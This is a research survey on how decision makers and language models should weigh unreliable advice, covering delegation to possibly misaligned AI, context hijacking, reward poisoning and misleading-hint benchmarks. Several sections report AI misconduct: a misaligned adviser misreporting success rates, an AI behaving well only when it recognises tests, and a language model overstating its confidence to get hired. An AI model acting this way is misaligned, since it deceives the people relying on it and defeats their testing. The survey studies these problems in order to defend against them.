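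The restrictions also determine in which groups the designer should delegate first. The floor cannot exceed the group's average success rate p, so for p below 1/2, the gain per unit of loss stays below 1/(1 − 2p). This limit is 9 in a group with a rate of 4/9 but only 1.25 in a group with a rate of 1/10. By symmetry, it is 2.5 in a group with a rate of 7/10. A designer who becomes less cautious therefore delegates first in the groups with success rates nearest 1/2, where the right treatment decision is least clear. Delegation starts when the weight on the worst case falls below 90% in the group with a rate of 4/9, 71% in the group with a rate of 7/10, and 56% in the group with a rate of 1/10.

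If that weight is the probability of misalignment, the designer can benefit from an AI that is aligned only a little more than 10% of the time, well below the two-action threshold of 1/2 in *Robust Trust*. This is possible because the designer knows, independently of the AI, how many patients are treated and the limit on what the inputs reveal. The benefit is very small near 10%, since hardly anyone receives the treatment. The limit on the inputs may be hard to establish, because the designer has to show that no combination of the data singles out patients below the floor. Fudenberg and Liang leave open how to derive such limits from real data.

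The cap on how many people are treated also matters. In the paper's first version, *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), the AI reported success rates and the designer treated every category with a reported rate of at least 1/2. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and an attribute that splits the population 40 to 60 identifies them exactly. A misaligned AI can report a success rate of two thirds for the larger category and zero for the smaller one. These rates average to the known 40%, so the designer cannot detect the lie and treats the 60% who do not need it. Fixing the treatment rate at 40% reduces the worst-case loss from 0.6 to 0.4.

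### A buyer who knows whether the signal is reliable

A decision maker can also get help from someone who knows whether the advice is good. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (Tang, Tao and Wang, 2026) studies a seller with one item, one buyer and an AI estimate of what the item is worth to the buyer. The estimate is either exactly right or a hallucination, meaning a random draw from the general population of buyers, and the seller does not know which. Consistency C is revenue when the estimate is right, as a share of the buyer's value. Robustness R is revenue when the estimate is a hallucination, as a share of the best revenue achievable without an estimate.

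If the buyer can see the estimate, consistency and robustness add up to at most 1. The seller can reach any split that adds up to exactly 1 by charging the estimated value with some probability and the best standard price otherwise. The player with unreliable forecasts in the prophet problem faces the same tradeoff.

If the seller keeps the estimate private and the buyer knows whether it is reliable, much better combinations of consistency and robustness are possible. Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The seller sets the price equal to the estimate but reveals it only after the buyer has agreed to buy. If the estimate is right, the buyer knows that the price equals her value and is just willing to accept, so the seller receives the full value. If the estimate is a hallucination, she expects to pay 1/2 and accepts only if her value is at least that much. The best price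 without an estimate is also 1/2, so consistency and robustness are both 1.

Not every distribution of values allows this. Tang and colleagues find the exact frontier for the worst distribution:

R = the minimum over β > 0 of (1 + β) − C(β + β²) ln(1 + 1/β)

Consistency and robustness can both be about 0.822, compared with 0.5 each when the estimate is public. The guaranteed robustness is about 0.97 when consistency is 0.5, and it is still 0.5 when consistency is perfect.

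A guessing game achieves this last pair. The seller sets a hidden price, which is the most profitable price at or above the estimate, and invites the buyer to guess the estimate. If she guesses correctly, the price drops to the estimate. If the estimate is right, the buyer guesses her own value and pays it. If it is a hallucination, she has practically no chance of guessing it and faces the hidden price. When the hallucinated estimate is below the best standard price, the hidden price is that standard price and the seller loses nothing. With higher estimates the seller loses some sales, but Tang and colleagues show that she always keeps at least half the best revenue.

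The improvement disappears if the buyer cannot tell whether the estimate is reliable. In the even-spread example, a buyer with a value of 0.3 who thinks there is a 50% chance of a hallucination expects to pay 0.4. She declines, and the seller loses the sale even when the estimate is right. The buyer must also trust the seller to charge the price set by the hidden estimate. *Randomly Wrong Signals* (Lobel, Moreira and Mouchtaki, 2025) covers only sellers who disclose their estimates, because buyers cannot verify a private one.

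### Handing over the decision

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a person should let an AI decide without such safeguards. They distinguish universal delegation (handing over every possible decision) from delegation in a particular context.

Universal delegation, in which a person hands every decision to an AI, is extremely demanding. Even if the two share the same values, the person must fully defer to the AI's expectations, so that on learning that the AI expects any quantity to be at least t, the person expects the same. If their values may differ, the AI must also share any preference between two options that the person would have after learning the AI's beliefs and values. If they disagreed about even one pair of options, the person should not hand over a decision between those two.

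In a particular context, the person only needs the AI to do better on average than they would alone. For example, a closed box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, so Alice gains 2 on average by opening it. Bob knows one value that is not in the box. If he shared Alice's values, he would open the box only when the odds were favourable, and she would gain 2.33 on average. But he values every outcome either 4 higher or 3 lower than she does, with equal probability, which reduces her average gain to 1.92. His misalignment lowers her gain by slightly more than his information raises it, so she should decide for herself.

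A second example has values of −400, 25, 100 and 225. Alice would leave the box closed, because opening it loses 12.5 on average. Bob again knows one value that is not in the box, but he weighs gains and losses by their square roots. Delegating to him earns Alice about 23 on average before any fee. Herrmann and colleagues add a fee of 50 and still favour delegation, but they also credit Bob with the losses he avoids by leaving the box closed. Counting only money, that fee leaves Alice worse off than if she never opened the box.

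An AI may also have options that the person lacks, which the paper calls its reach. Suppose Alice meets one of three boxes and can choose only whether to open it. She earns 0.67 on average. Bob has the same beliefs and values but may also meet two better boxes, so he earns 1.9 on average. Alice should delegate to him even if he keeps up to 1.2 for himself. Reach can also make delegation worse, because an AI with more options may cause losses that the person could not.

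These results are compatible with the trust region, which decision makers choose for a particular decision. They suggest that one level of trust for all uses of an AI system would be too high for some decisions and too low for others.

### When the alignment probability is wrong

The trust region in the worked example assumes that α is known. A region designed for 90% alignment does worse than ignoring the adviser if true alignment is below about 73%, and one designed for 99% does worse below about 82%. A guessed α therefore acts as a trust parameter, as a guessed rate of corruption does. Designing the region for a reliable lower limit on the true α preserves the guarantee.

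Such a limit is hard to establish by testing, because a misaligned AI may behave well when it recognises a test. Fudenberg and Liang describe work by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) showing that, with enough tests, a misaligned AI either reveals its misalignment or behaves well throughout to avoid detection. This result holds only if the AI cannot tell tests from real tasks.

Lobel and colleagues show that when failures are random, a good rule can keep its general form even if the failure rate is unknown. Their seller sees an estimate of a buyer's value that is exact with probability 1 − γ and otherwise a random draw from the population. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.6, the best rule is to ignore estimates below 1/6 and charge 1/2, charge the estimate itself between 1/6 and 5/6, and charge 5/6 for anything higher. For other distributions, it can be best to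 follow the estimate again at the very top. A seller who does not know γ can instead minimise the largest possible shortfall in revenue over all values of γ. This rule still ignores low estimates, follows middle ones and limits high ones, but its upper limit rises with the estimate.

The middle range needs a correction if even the good estimates are slightly inaccurate. A seller who charges exactly the estimated value loses the sale whenever the estimate is a little too high. Lobel and colleagues therefore subtract a margin that depends on the size of these errors, which brings revenue back close to the optimum.

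### When the payoffs are unknown

Two people who receive the same advice from the same adviser can need different trust regions. In the medical example, if a missed illness does more harm than an unnecessary test, the region shifts upwards, so the doctor believes high estimates of disease more readily and low estimates less readily. The order in which Fudenberg and Liang's designer delegates groups also changes if the treatment's benefit and harm differ in size.

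A language model often does not know how the user will use its answer. A summary of a drug's side effects may be used in a school essay or to decide a prescription. No single rule for trusting advice can be optimal for both, and a rule that is safe for the prescription may discard advice that would improve the essay. The model also has to derive a probability from a document before it can clip that probability.

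### When the adviser will be back

The models described so far cover a single decision. When decisions repeat, the decision maker can learn from the adviser's record, and the adviser has a reputation to protect. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study an AI that reports high or low confidence before each task. The user then either pays the AI to do the task or does it herself. The AI may be honest or strategic, and a strategic AI maximizes how often it is paid.

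In the two-round version of the game, the strategic AI provably never reports honestly in equilibrium. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would attribute a failure after a high-confidence report to bad luck. The AI could then exaggerate without damaging its reputation, so her belief would be wrong. The AI also sometimes benefits from understating its confidence. The user sees how well it performs only when she hires it, so an AI that expects to fail can avoid being tested by reporting low confidence.

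Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the AI's place and told it the true probability that it would succeed. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it had been told it would probably fail. They calculated that its reports destroyed 68% of the gains from delegation. Information missing from the reports accounted for 71% of that loss, and even a user who fully understood the model's strategy could not recover that information. Since the model had been told its chances, better calibration would not have solved the problem. The model was not trying to harm the user, unlike the misaligned adviser in *Robust Trust*.

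Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a person who faces many similar decisions can learn by trial and error whether to delegate. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning algorithm approached the best policy. They caution that this approach becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. It also requires delegation to have a fixed average payoff, a condition that a strategic adviser can violate. If aligned and misaligned advisers act identically for the first fifty rounds, Bayes' rule leaves α at its initial value.

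## Theorems about transformers that learn from corrupted context

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its context, without any change to its weights. Given "sea → mer, bread → pain, dog →", a model continues with "chien", even without an instruction to translate into French. Wrong examples can teach the wrong task in the same way. Theorists study this in simplified transformers (the neural networks behind current language models), where they can calculate how much a set of examples changes the answer.

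### Examples as evidence about the task

In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues explained in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference. In their account, every training document has a hidden theme, and a model that predicts text well must infer the theme from the words so far. The examples in a prompt are evidence about the task. Suppose translation into French has a prior probability of one in 1,000, and each word pair is 50 times as likely under that task as under the alternatives. Two pairs raise the probability to 71%, and three to 99%. Xie and colleagues proved that with enough examples an ideal predictor reaches the lowest possible error, if the examples distinguish the right theme from the others.

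Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, applied similar reasoning to unwanted behaviour. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, the same form as Huber's contamination model. Here P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. If each sentence typical of P₋ is about e^β times as likely under P₋ as under P₊, then n of them multiply the odds of P₋ by about e^(βn). A long enough prompt of such sentences therefore makes the bad component dominate, however small α is.

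Under the theorem, a prompt of (1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/η) + ln 4) sentences is enough to bring the model's average behaviour score to within η of the bad component's level, or lower. Suppose α is one in a billion and β is 7, so each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad component by about 1,100. Three sentences bring the odds to about even, and a fourth brings them above 1,000 to 1. Training that makes the behaviour 1,000 times rarer adds only about one sentence to the prompt, as does sampling 1,000 answers and returning the best-behaved one.

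Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B chat, using a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable as a stand-in for P₋, since nobody can extract the real component. They estimated that about three sentences would be enough to make the model disagreeable, and it changed at about that length. A preset prompt that asked for good behaviour delayed the change by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was about five times smaller in the model before it was trained on human ratings of its answers. They conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to elicit.

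The proof adapts an earlier proof about how models learn from examples. When β is large, the model can identify the user's task from a few sentences, but a few hostile sentences can also make it settle on the wrong task.

The argument assumes that P₋ stays bad after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from P₊ however long the prompt grows. The experiment is consistent with such a component in one model, but training might produce a model without one, such as one that refuses more firmly as hostile text accumulates. The result about sampling also assumes that the system always returns one of its answers, so it does not cover a filter that can withhold them all.

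Later work analyses explicit transformers instead of an abstract mixture. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) describes a 2025 paper by Fu and colleagues showing that training against short hostile suffixes can improve robustness to longer ones.

### Attention as gradient descent

Most of these explicit results concern linear transformers. An ordinary transformer compares pieces of its context and turns the similarity scores into positive weights that add up to 1, a step called softmax. A linear transformer omits that step, which makes its output simple enough to analyse exactly.

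Each layer of a linear transformer can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in its context. The computation starts with a rule w, a list of numbers that predicts the label of an input x as the sum of products ⟨w, x⟩. Each step changes w to reduce the squared error on those examples. The rule exists only while the model processes the prompt, and the model's own weights stay fixed.

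One false example can change such a predictor's output without limit. After one step from w = 0, the prediction for a query q is the step size times the sum of yᵢ⟨xᵢ, q⟩ over all examples. Changing one label yᵢ moves the prediction in proportion to the change, so the predictor, like the mean, has a breakdown point of zero. Kumano cites a 2025 proof by Anwar and colleagues that altered examples can make a transformer output any value for an unaltered query.

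### True examples that mislead

Even true examples can change a model's answer, an effect known as context hijacking. GPT-2, an early language model, completes "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis". In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put copies of the true sentence "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball" before this prompt. The 12-layer version of GPT-2 switched to "basketball" after two copies, the 24-layer version after eight and the 36-layer version after eleven.

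The theorem covers a transformer trained on yes-or-no classification tasks. Each input has d features, and a straight boundary separates the two labels. The boundary varies from task to task around an average that the model has memorised. The model trains on prompts with n honest examples. At test time, the prompt contains N copies of one slanted example, which is the point on the boundary nearest to the query, given the opposite label to the query's. This is the limiting case of a correctly labelled example just across the boundary.

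The best linear transformer with L layers starts from the memorised average and takes L steps, each of a size proportional to 1/(nL) up to logarithmic factors. Part of the query's score comes from features it shares with the slanted example, and the rest comes from its distance to the boundary, which determines the correct label. The copies pull the first part towards the wrong label and don't change the second. If the step size is exactly 1/(nL), each step closes a share Nd/(nL) of the remaining distance, so a share (1 − Nd/(nL))^L remains after L steps. The error bound of Li and colleagues, which rises with N and falls with n and L, contains the same expression.

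Suppose the correct label is +1, the second part of the score is 0.5 and the first part starts at 0. The answer flips once the first part falls below −0.5. With ten features and training prompts of 1,000 examples, flipping it takes 51 copies with one layer, 59 with two, 64 with four and 70 with unlimited depth. Doubling the length of the training prompts roughly doubles these figures. Depth helps much less here than it appears to in the GPT-2 results, but the larger GPT-2 versions are also wider, so those results do not isolate the effect of depth.

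The small steps that protect the model also slow its learning from honest examples. In the same setting, 50 random honest examples move the rule only about 5% of the way from the memorised average to the rule they support. The slanted copies are about d times as effective because they all push the rule in the direction that matters for this query. The length of the training prompts sets the step size, which acts as a trust parameter.

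The theorem assumes that training finds the best possible parameters and that n is at least on the order of d² and dL. It gives an upper bound on the error, so it does not prove that a shallow model must do worse. In simulations, however, trained linear transformers followed the predicted order. Accuracy fell towards 50% as copies accumulated, and deeper models and models trained on longer prompts did better.

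### Capacity and the number of examples

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, study a model whose tasks are linear regressions, with N noisy examples of the task in each prompt. An adversary can shift the distribution of tasks by a Wasserstein distance of up to ρ. If the spread of tasks stays the same, ρ is the farthest the average task can move.

For a linear transformer with one layer, they bound the worst-case error by

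ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + terms of order 1/N,

where C₁ and C₂ do not depend on ρ, m or N. The number m is the dimension of an attention head, one of the parallel units that compare pieces of context, and stands for the model's capacity. Holding the middle term fixed, the tolerable shift grows with √m, so a model needs four times the capacity to withstand twice the shift. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the number of extra examples needed to keep the error unchanged grows with ρ².

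The square-root law depends on the proof's assumption about how heads of different sizes behave, which is that the model's sensitivity to a shift is at most of order √(d/m). The ρ² rule does not follow directly from the bound, because the bound's middle term does not depend on the number of examples in the prompt. Holding the last term fixed would require the number of examples to grow in proportion to ρ⁴.

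Simulations support both rules more directly. The tolerable shift grew with m to the power 0.45, close to the predicted 0.5. The number of extra examples needed fell from about 1,195ρ² at m = 16 to 675ρ² at m = 256, a 44% reduction for sixteen times the capacity.

The team also flipped labels in prompts for 21 real language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, and recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples, this share was 44% for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 51% for 1.5 billion and 59% for 3 billion. The tests flipped at most half of the labels, so the figures above 50% must be extrapolations. When half of the labels are wrong, the labels carry no information about the rule, so a model that still scores 70% must be using what it already knew. The measure therefore reflects both robustness to bad examples and accuracy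 from prior knowledge.

Size and depth did not always help. With four examples, the 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 7-billion-parameter one (60% against 57%). In the Cerebras-GPT family, a 24-layer model tolerated 20% flipped labels, while a 12-layer model tolerated 30%. Under the hijacking theorem, the deeper model should have tolerated more.

### When robustness needs √d examples

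Kumano leaves the examples uncorrupted and lets an attacker alter the query, as when someone slightly changes an image before a model classifies it. This setting allows an exact calculation of how much an in-context learner loses by being robust, although it does not involve corrupted context in the usual sense.

In each task, the inputs form two clouds of points, one for each label, on opposite sides of the origin. The direction between the clouds changes at random from task to task, and the model must infer it from the examples in the prompt. Adversarial training, which trains the model on the most damaging permitted changes to the query, lets a deep enough linear transformer approach the lowest possible error under attack. The excess error shrinks like 1/√T + 1/N, where T is the number of training tasks and N is the number of examples in each prompt. With ordinary training, some excess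 error always remains if the features that separate the labels differ in variance.

A case with two features shows why. The first has a mean of 3 for one label and −3 for the other, with a standard deviation of 2. The second has means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Without an attack, the best classifier divides each mean by its variance, giving weights of 0.75 and 4, so it relies mostly on the second feature. An attacker who can move the query by a distance of 1 can cancel that feature's average signal. The best defence adds a constant τ to each variance. Here τ = 1, so the weights become 0.6 and 0.8.

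| Classifier | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best without attack | 0.6% | 19% |
| Best under attack | 2.0% | 10% |

The loss on unaltered queries remains even with unlimited training tasks and examples. It disappears if both features have the same variance, because adding τ then scales both weights equally and leaves every decision unchanged.

Robustness can also require more examples. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the centre of each cloud is 100 from the origin. The model estimates the direction of the centre by averaging its examples. With a single example, the estimate is about 45 degrees off, but the average query is still about 71 standard deviations on the correct side, so ordinary errors almost never occur.

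Suppose an attacker can now move the query by 98. With perfect knowledge of the direction, a margin of 2 remains and the error is 2.3%. With one example, the attacker nearly always wins. With 25 examples the error is about 48%, with 100 it is 6.6%, and with 400 it is 3.0%. Kumano proves that the number of examples needed to come within a fixed distance of the best error grows like √d, which is 100 here, and that no linear transformer of any depth can improve on this rate.

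The √d result applies when the attack cancels all but a small, fixed part of the signal. If the attacker could move the query by only 50, one example would still leave a margin of about 21 standard deviations, and robustness would need no extra examples.

Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention to classify images from categories absent from training. On the Caltech-256 dataset, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 77.4% to 67.0%. The tradeoff between consistency and robustness therefore differed considerably between the two datasets.

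### Learning from poisoned rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions and learns from the rewards that follow. A transformer can learn this way in context by reading the record of its past actions and rewards, so anyone who falsifies the record can mislead it. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) trained such a transformer against attackers that were learning at the same time.

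The main test is a bandit problem. The agent makes 500 choices among five options, each with an unknown average reward between 0 and 1. On 40% of steps, an attacker adds or subtracts an amount that depends on the option, with a penalty for large changes. Subtracting 1 on those steps lowers an option's average reported reward from 0.8 to 0.4, so it appears worse than an unaltered option with an average of 0.5.

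The table shows regret, which is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. Choosing at random would lose about 167. Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that it is the best. The trimmed-mean method discards extreme rewards and then favours options whose average could plausibly be high.

| Method | No attack | Random attack | Attack trained against the method |
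|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with adversarial training | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Transformer without it | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 33.9 | 92.5 |
| Trimmed-mean method | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |

Adversarial training reduced the loss under a trained attack by more than half and added little to the loss when there was no attack. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the transformer benefits from having learned the range of likely rewards and how attackers alter them. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a known form of corruption has a best response. Under the random attacks, which took a different form, the trained transformer did worse than every other method in the table.

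The trained transformer lost its advantage when the attacker adapted to the agent's past choices. Its regret rose to 88, about the same as the trimmed-mean method's 85. Training against adaptive attackers reduced regret under this attack to 37 but raised the estimated regret without an attack from 14 to 21, though this last estimate is imprecise.

The drawback of adversarial training was clearer in a maze with two hidden goals. Without an attack, the training reduced the average reward from 307 to 267. Under attacks trained against each version, it raised the reward from 144 to 242.

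These results are experimental. If training reached a point where neither the agent nor the attacker could improve, the agent's performance should hold against any attack within the same limits, but nobody has proved that training gets there. The method also requires knowing the best action in every training task. Replacing 30% of these best actions with second-best ones doubled regret to 26 without an attack and raised it to 41 with one.

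### What is missing for full language models

The requirements for robustness differ between these results because the attackers control different things. Slanted examples, shifted tasks, altered queries and falsified rewards each need their own analysis, and the rates do not transfer. In the √d theorem, d counts the features of an input whose distribution is known, and the attack moves that input slightly. The theorem therefore does not imply that a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers needs √4,096 = 64 examples to resist a false document.

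Softmax weights add up to 1, which limits the influence of a single example, but one example can still receive nearly all the weight. Ordinary transformers also pass the result through further nonlinear layers, where the equivalence with simple gradient descent no longer holds. Zhang and colleagues identify this equivalence as the main obstacle to extending their theorem.

Text also gives an attacker options that these theoretical models exclude, such as an instruction to disregard the other documents. The theorems about linear transformers assume that tasks come from one simple family, so the possible kinds of rules are fixed in advance. That assumption doesn't fit a language model that may receive a legal question, a program and a forged email in the same prompt.

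Only the √d theorem includes a lower bound on what its class of transformers can achieve, and it covers altered queries with uncorrupted examples. To find the tradeoff frontier for corrupted context, theorists would have to fix the share of false examples and prove how much accuracy on uncorrupted prompts any softmax transformer must lose to be robust to them.

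## Experiments on models given helpful and misleading information

Experiments can measure the tradeoff in full-sized language models, which the theorems do not yet cover. In an adequate design, a model answers the same questions with no context, with helpful context and with misleading context. Comparing each score with context to the score without it gives the gain from good advice and the loss from bad advice. Because the questions stay the same, neither difference can come from one set of questions being harder than another.

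Leaving out the helpful condition can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model ignores all context and answers 70% of questions correctly in every condition. Another scores 70% without context, 95% with helpful context and 60% with misleading context. A test with only misleading context puts the first model ahead by 10 points, but the second is more accurate on average unless more than 71% of the contexts are misleading.

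### How often a misleading hint flips a correct answer

Sun and colleagues built their benchmark, MIST, on this design and added irrelevant text as a fourth condition. They took 800 of its 1,000 questions from existing tests of mathematics, science and common sense. Annotators wrote the other 200, which are longer scenarios involving tasks such as interpreting a workplace policy. For each question, an annotator wrote two hints in the same style and with similar confidence, one pointing to the right answer and the other to a plausible wrong one. The hints imitate nine kinds of source, including answer keys, retrieved documents and forum replies. A second annotator checked that the misleading hint did not make the wrong answer correct and that the irrelevant text contained no clues to the answer.

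The main measure is the flip rate, the share of the questions a model answers correctly alone that it gets wrong with a misleading hint. It ranged from 10.5% for GPT 5.5 to 51.7% for the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. On average, misleading hints lowered accuracy by 17.1 points across the 23 models. High accuracy did not guarantee a low flip rate. Seed 1.8 answered 93.3% of the questions correctly alone, and the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters answered 84.7%. But Seed 1.8 had a flip rate of 39.7%, about twice that of the Qwen2.5 model.

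A flip rate can also exaggerate how persuasive the hints are. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model flipped on 50.1% of its correct answers, but its accuracy fell only from 39.5% to 32.3% because it lost about 198 correct answers and gained about 126 on other questions. Hints towards wrong answers are unlikely to have helped it find those 126, so many of its answers were probably close to guesses.

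How often GPT 5.5 flipped depended heavily on the apparent source of the hint. It flipped on 25.5% of questions when the hint looked like a retrieved document, 18.3% when it looked like an answer key, 2.6% when it looked like a forum reply, and never when it was presented as the user's own belief. Giving more weight to an answer key than to a forum reply is sensible if the labels are genuine, but an attacker can choose the label. GPT 5.5 also flipped on 26.4% of yes-or-no questions but only 0.7% of questions with a numerical answer, perhaps because a model can check a numerical hint by doing the calculation.

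### Training on helpful and misleading hints together

SCOPE, the training method that Sun and colleagues propose, finds questions outside the test set that a model answers correctly alone but wrongly with a misleading hint. It then pairs the wrong response with a correct one, normally the model's own answer without a hint. If that answer is unusable, the same model writes another with the help of a private note, which SCOPE leaves out of the training prompts.

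The next step is direct preference optimisation, a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse responses. For a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻ to the same prompt, the loss is

−log σ(β[log(π(r⁺)/π₀(r⁺)) − log(π(r⁻)/π₀(r⁻))]).

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response, π₀ is that probability before training, β is a fixed scale, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

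SCOPE applies this loss to the same pair of responses after four versions of the prompt, with a misleading hint, a correct hint, irrelevant text or nothing added. Each version makes up a quarter of the training data. For comparison, Sun and colleagues also trained models on the misleading prompts alone and tried a fixed warning that external context might be unreliable.

| Model and method | No hint | Correct hint | Misleading hint | Flip rate |
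|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 94.5% | 98.1% | 62.5% | 35.0% |
| With a warning | 92.8% | 96.5% | 80.2% | 18.3% |
| Trained on misleading hints only | 91.7% | 95.4% | 80.5% | 19.1% |
| Trained with SCOPE | 95.0% | 98.1% | 80.7% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 69.5% | 78.5% | 54.4% | 31.5% |
| With a warning | 69.0% | 77.2% | 62.0% | 21.6% |
| Trained on misleading hints only | 70.9% | 56.4% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
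| Trained with SCOPE | 72.0% | 80.0% | 63.1% | 20.6% |

SCOPE made both models more robust to misleading hints, without measurably reducing or clearly improving their consistency. Llama's accuracy rose by 1.5 points with correct hints, which is about the size of the statistical uncertainty, and by 2.5 points without hints. Its gain from a correct hint therefore shrank slightly, from 9.0 to 8.0 points, and Qwen's fell from 3.6 to 3.1. The loss from a misleading hint fell much more, so the break-even share of misleading hints rose from 10% to 18% for Qwen and from 37% to 47% for Llama.

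With misleading hints, the warning alone improved Qwen's results by 17.7 points, nearly as much as SCOPE's 18.2. The main advantage of the training was avoiding the warning's losses of 1.6 points with correct hints and 1.7 points with no hint. When Sun and colleagues left the correct-hint examples out of SCOPE, Qwen's flip rate fell slightly further, to 15.7%, but its accuracy with correct hints dropped to 96.6%. Pairing responses with unrelated prompts was more harmful, raising the flip rate to 23.6%.

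Every MIST question can be answered without help, so the original Qwen model could gain at most 5.5 points from a correct hint. SCOPE also rewards the same answer whatever the hint, on questions for which a correct response is already available. This can teach a model to keep an answer it can reach alone, but it gives little practice in judging a source when the model has no answer of its own, such as on a question about last week's prices.

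Tests on other benchmarks gave mixed results. On arithmetic problems that contain irrelevant sentences, SCOPE raised the Llama model's accuracy from 80.7% to 90.7%. But on a test of how often models echo a user's mistaken belief, the Llama model's rate fell only from 14.3% to 14.0%, and the Qwen model's stayed at 18.0%. Each test had 300 questions.

### Too much weight on disagreement

If an adviser's accuracy is known, Bayes' rule determines how far its answer should change a model's confidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compared several models' changes in confidence with this standard. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google Research and University College London asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy between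 50% and 100%, had given the same answer or the opposite one. The other model was fictional, so the experimenters could set its answers and stated accuracy freely. They used 2,000 questions and measured Gemma's confidence by the probabilities it gave the two options, rescaled to match its actual accuracy.

When the adviser disagreed, Gemma's confidence fell by about 2.6 times the correct amount on average. When the adviser agreed, it rose by only about 1.1 times the correct amount. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's odds of 4 to 1 should fall to 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7 to 1, which is a confidence of 63%, so it should keep its answer. Gemma's average overreaction would take the confidence down to about 37%, and the model would switch.

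Advice with a stated accuracy of 50% is no better than a coin toss and should have no effect. But when the experimenters hid Gemma's first answer from it, the model usually changed its answer in response to such advice if its initial confidence was below 77%. At a stated accuracy of 70%, this threshold rose to 96%.

When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer in 39.2% of cases if it could see its first answer and in 85.0% if it could not. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 points. After allowing for this increase, Kumaran and colleagues still found that opposing advice had twice its proper weight. GPT-4o, tested on 500 questions per condition, also tended to keep answers it could see and gave opposing advice too much weight. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all.

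Correcting these errors would improve models without a tradeoff. When the stated accuracy is true, a model that weighs opposing advice correctly will be more accurate on average than one that overreacts to it. Showing the model its own answer is a cruder remedy, because it makes the model respond less to good corrections as well as bad ones.

### A trust parameter inside the model

Researchers can also change how much a model relies on context by altering its internal calculations. As a language model processes text, it passes a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, from one layer to the next. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in these numbers that distinguishes answers based on memory from answers based on context.

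In one experiment, researchers gave models questions such as "What is the capital of France?", both alone and after a passage saying that the capital is Lyon. At the layer where the activations differed most between the two prompts, they averaged the activations for each kind of prompt and took the difference between the averages. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations while a model reads a new prompt pushes the model towards the answer it has memorised, and subtracting a multiple pushes it towards the answer in the passage.

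The method could push four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters towards either their memorised facts or the passage they were given. On NQ-Swap, a set of questions with altered passages, pushing towards memory raised the share of answers that gave only the memorised fact from 33.7% to 56.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 32.8% to 80.9% for Gemma 2 9B. Pushing towards the passage raised the share that gave only the passage's answer from 49.4% to 55.5% for Llama and from 52.6% to 65.4% for Gemma. Directions computed from randomly divided prompts had almost no effect.

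The size of the push sets how much the model relies on a passage, whether or not the passage is true. Lou and colleagues report that pushing towards context also helped models use retrieved documents, earlier conversations and explicit rules, in tasks where that information was worth using. On NQ-Swap, the same push made models repeat more false answers. A fixed push therefore trades consistency against robustness. Improving both would require a separate signal of each passage's reliability to set the push for that passage.

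### Hints for writing a data analysis

When a model writes a program to analyze data, a hint affects the result only if the model follows it in the program. Luo, Xian and colleagues (2025), in *AssistedDS*, tested this with ten artificial datasets and five from competitions on the data-science site Kaggle. For the artificial data, they knew which variables determined the outcome. They gave the model helpful hints to add a useful variable they had withheld, and adversarial hints to delete an important one. They ran each setting five times on three OpenAI models and compared the results with those obtained without hints.

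| Model | Helpful hints adopted | Adversarial hints adopted |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o-mini could not tell helpful hints from adversarial ones, and its predictions became up to 32% worse with adversarial hints. The reasoning model, o4-mini, adopted just as many helpful hints but rejected 40% of the adversarial ones. When given both kinds together, o4-mini still predicted better than with no hints, while the other two models predicted worse.

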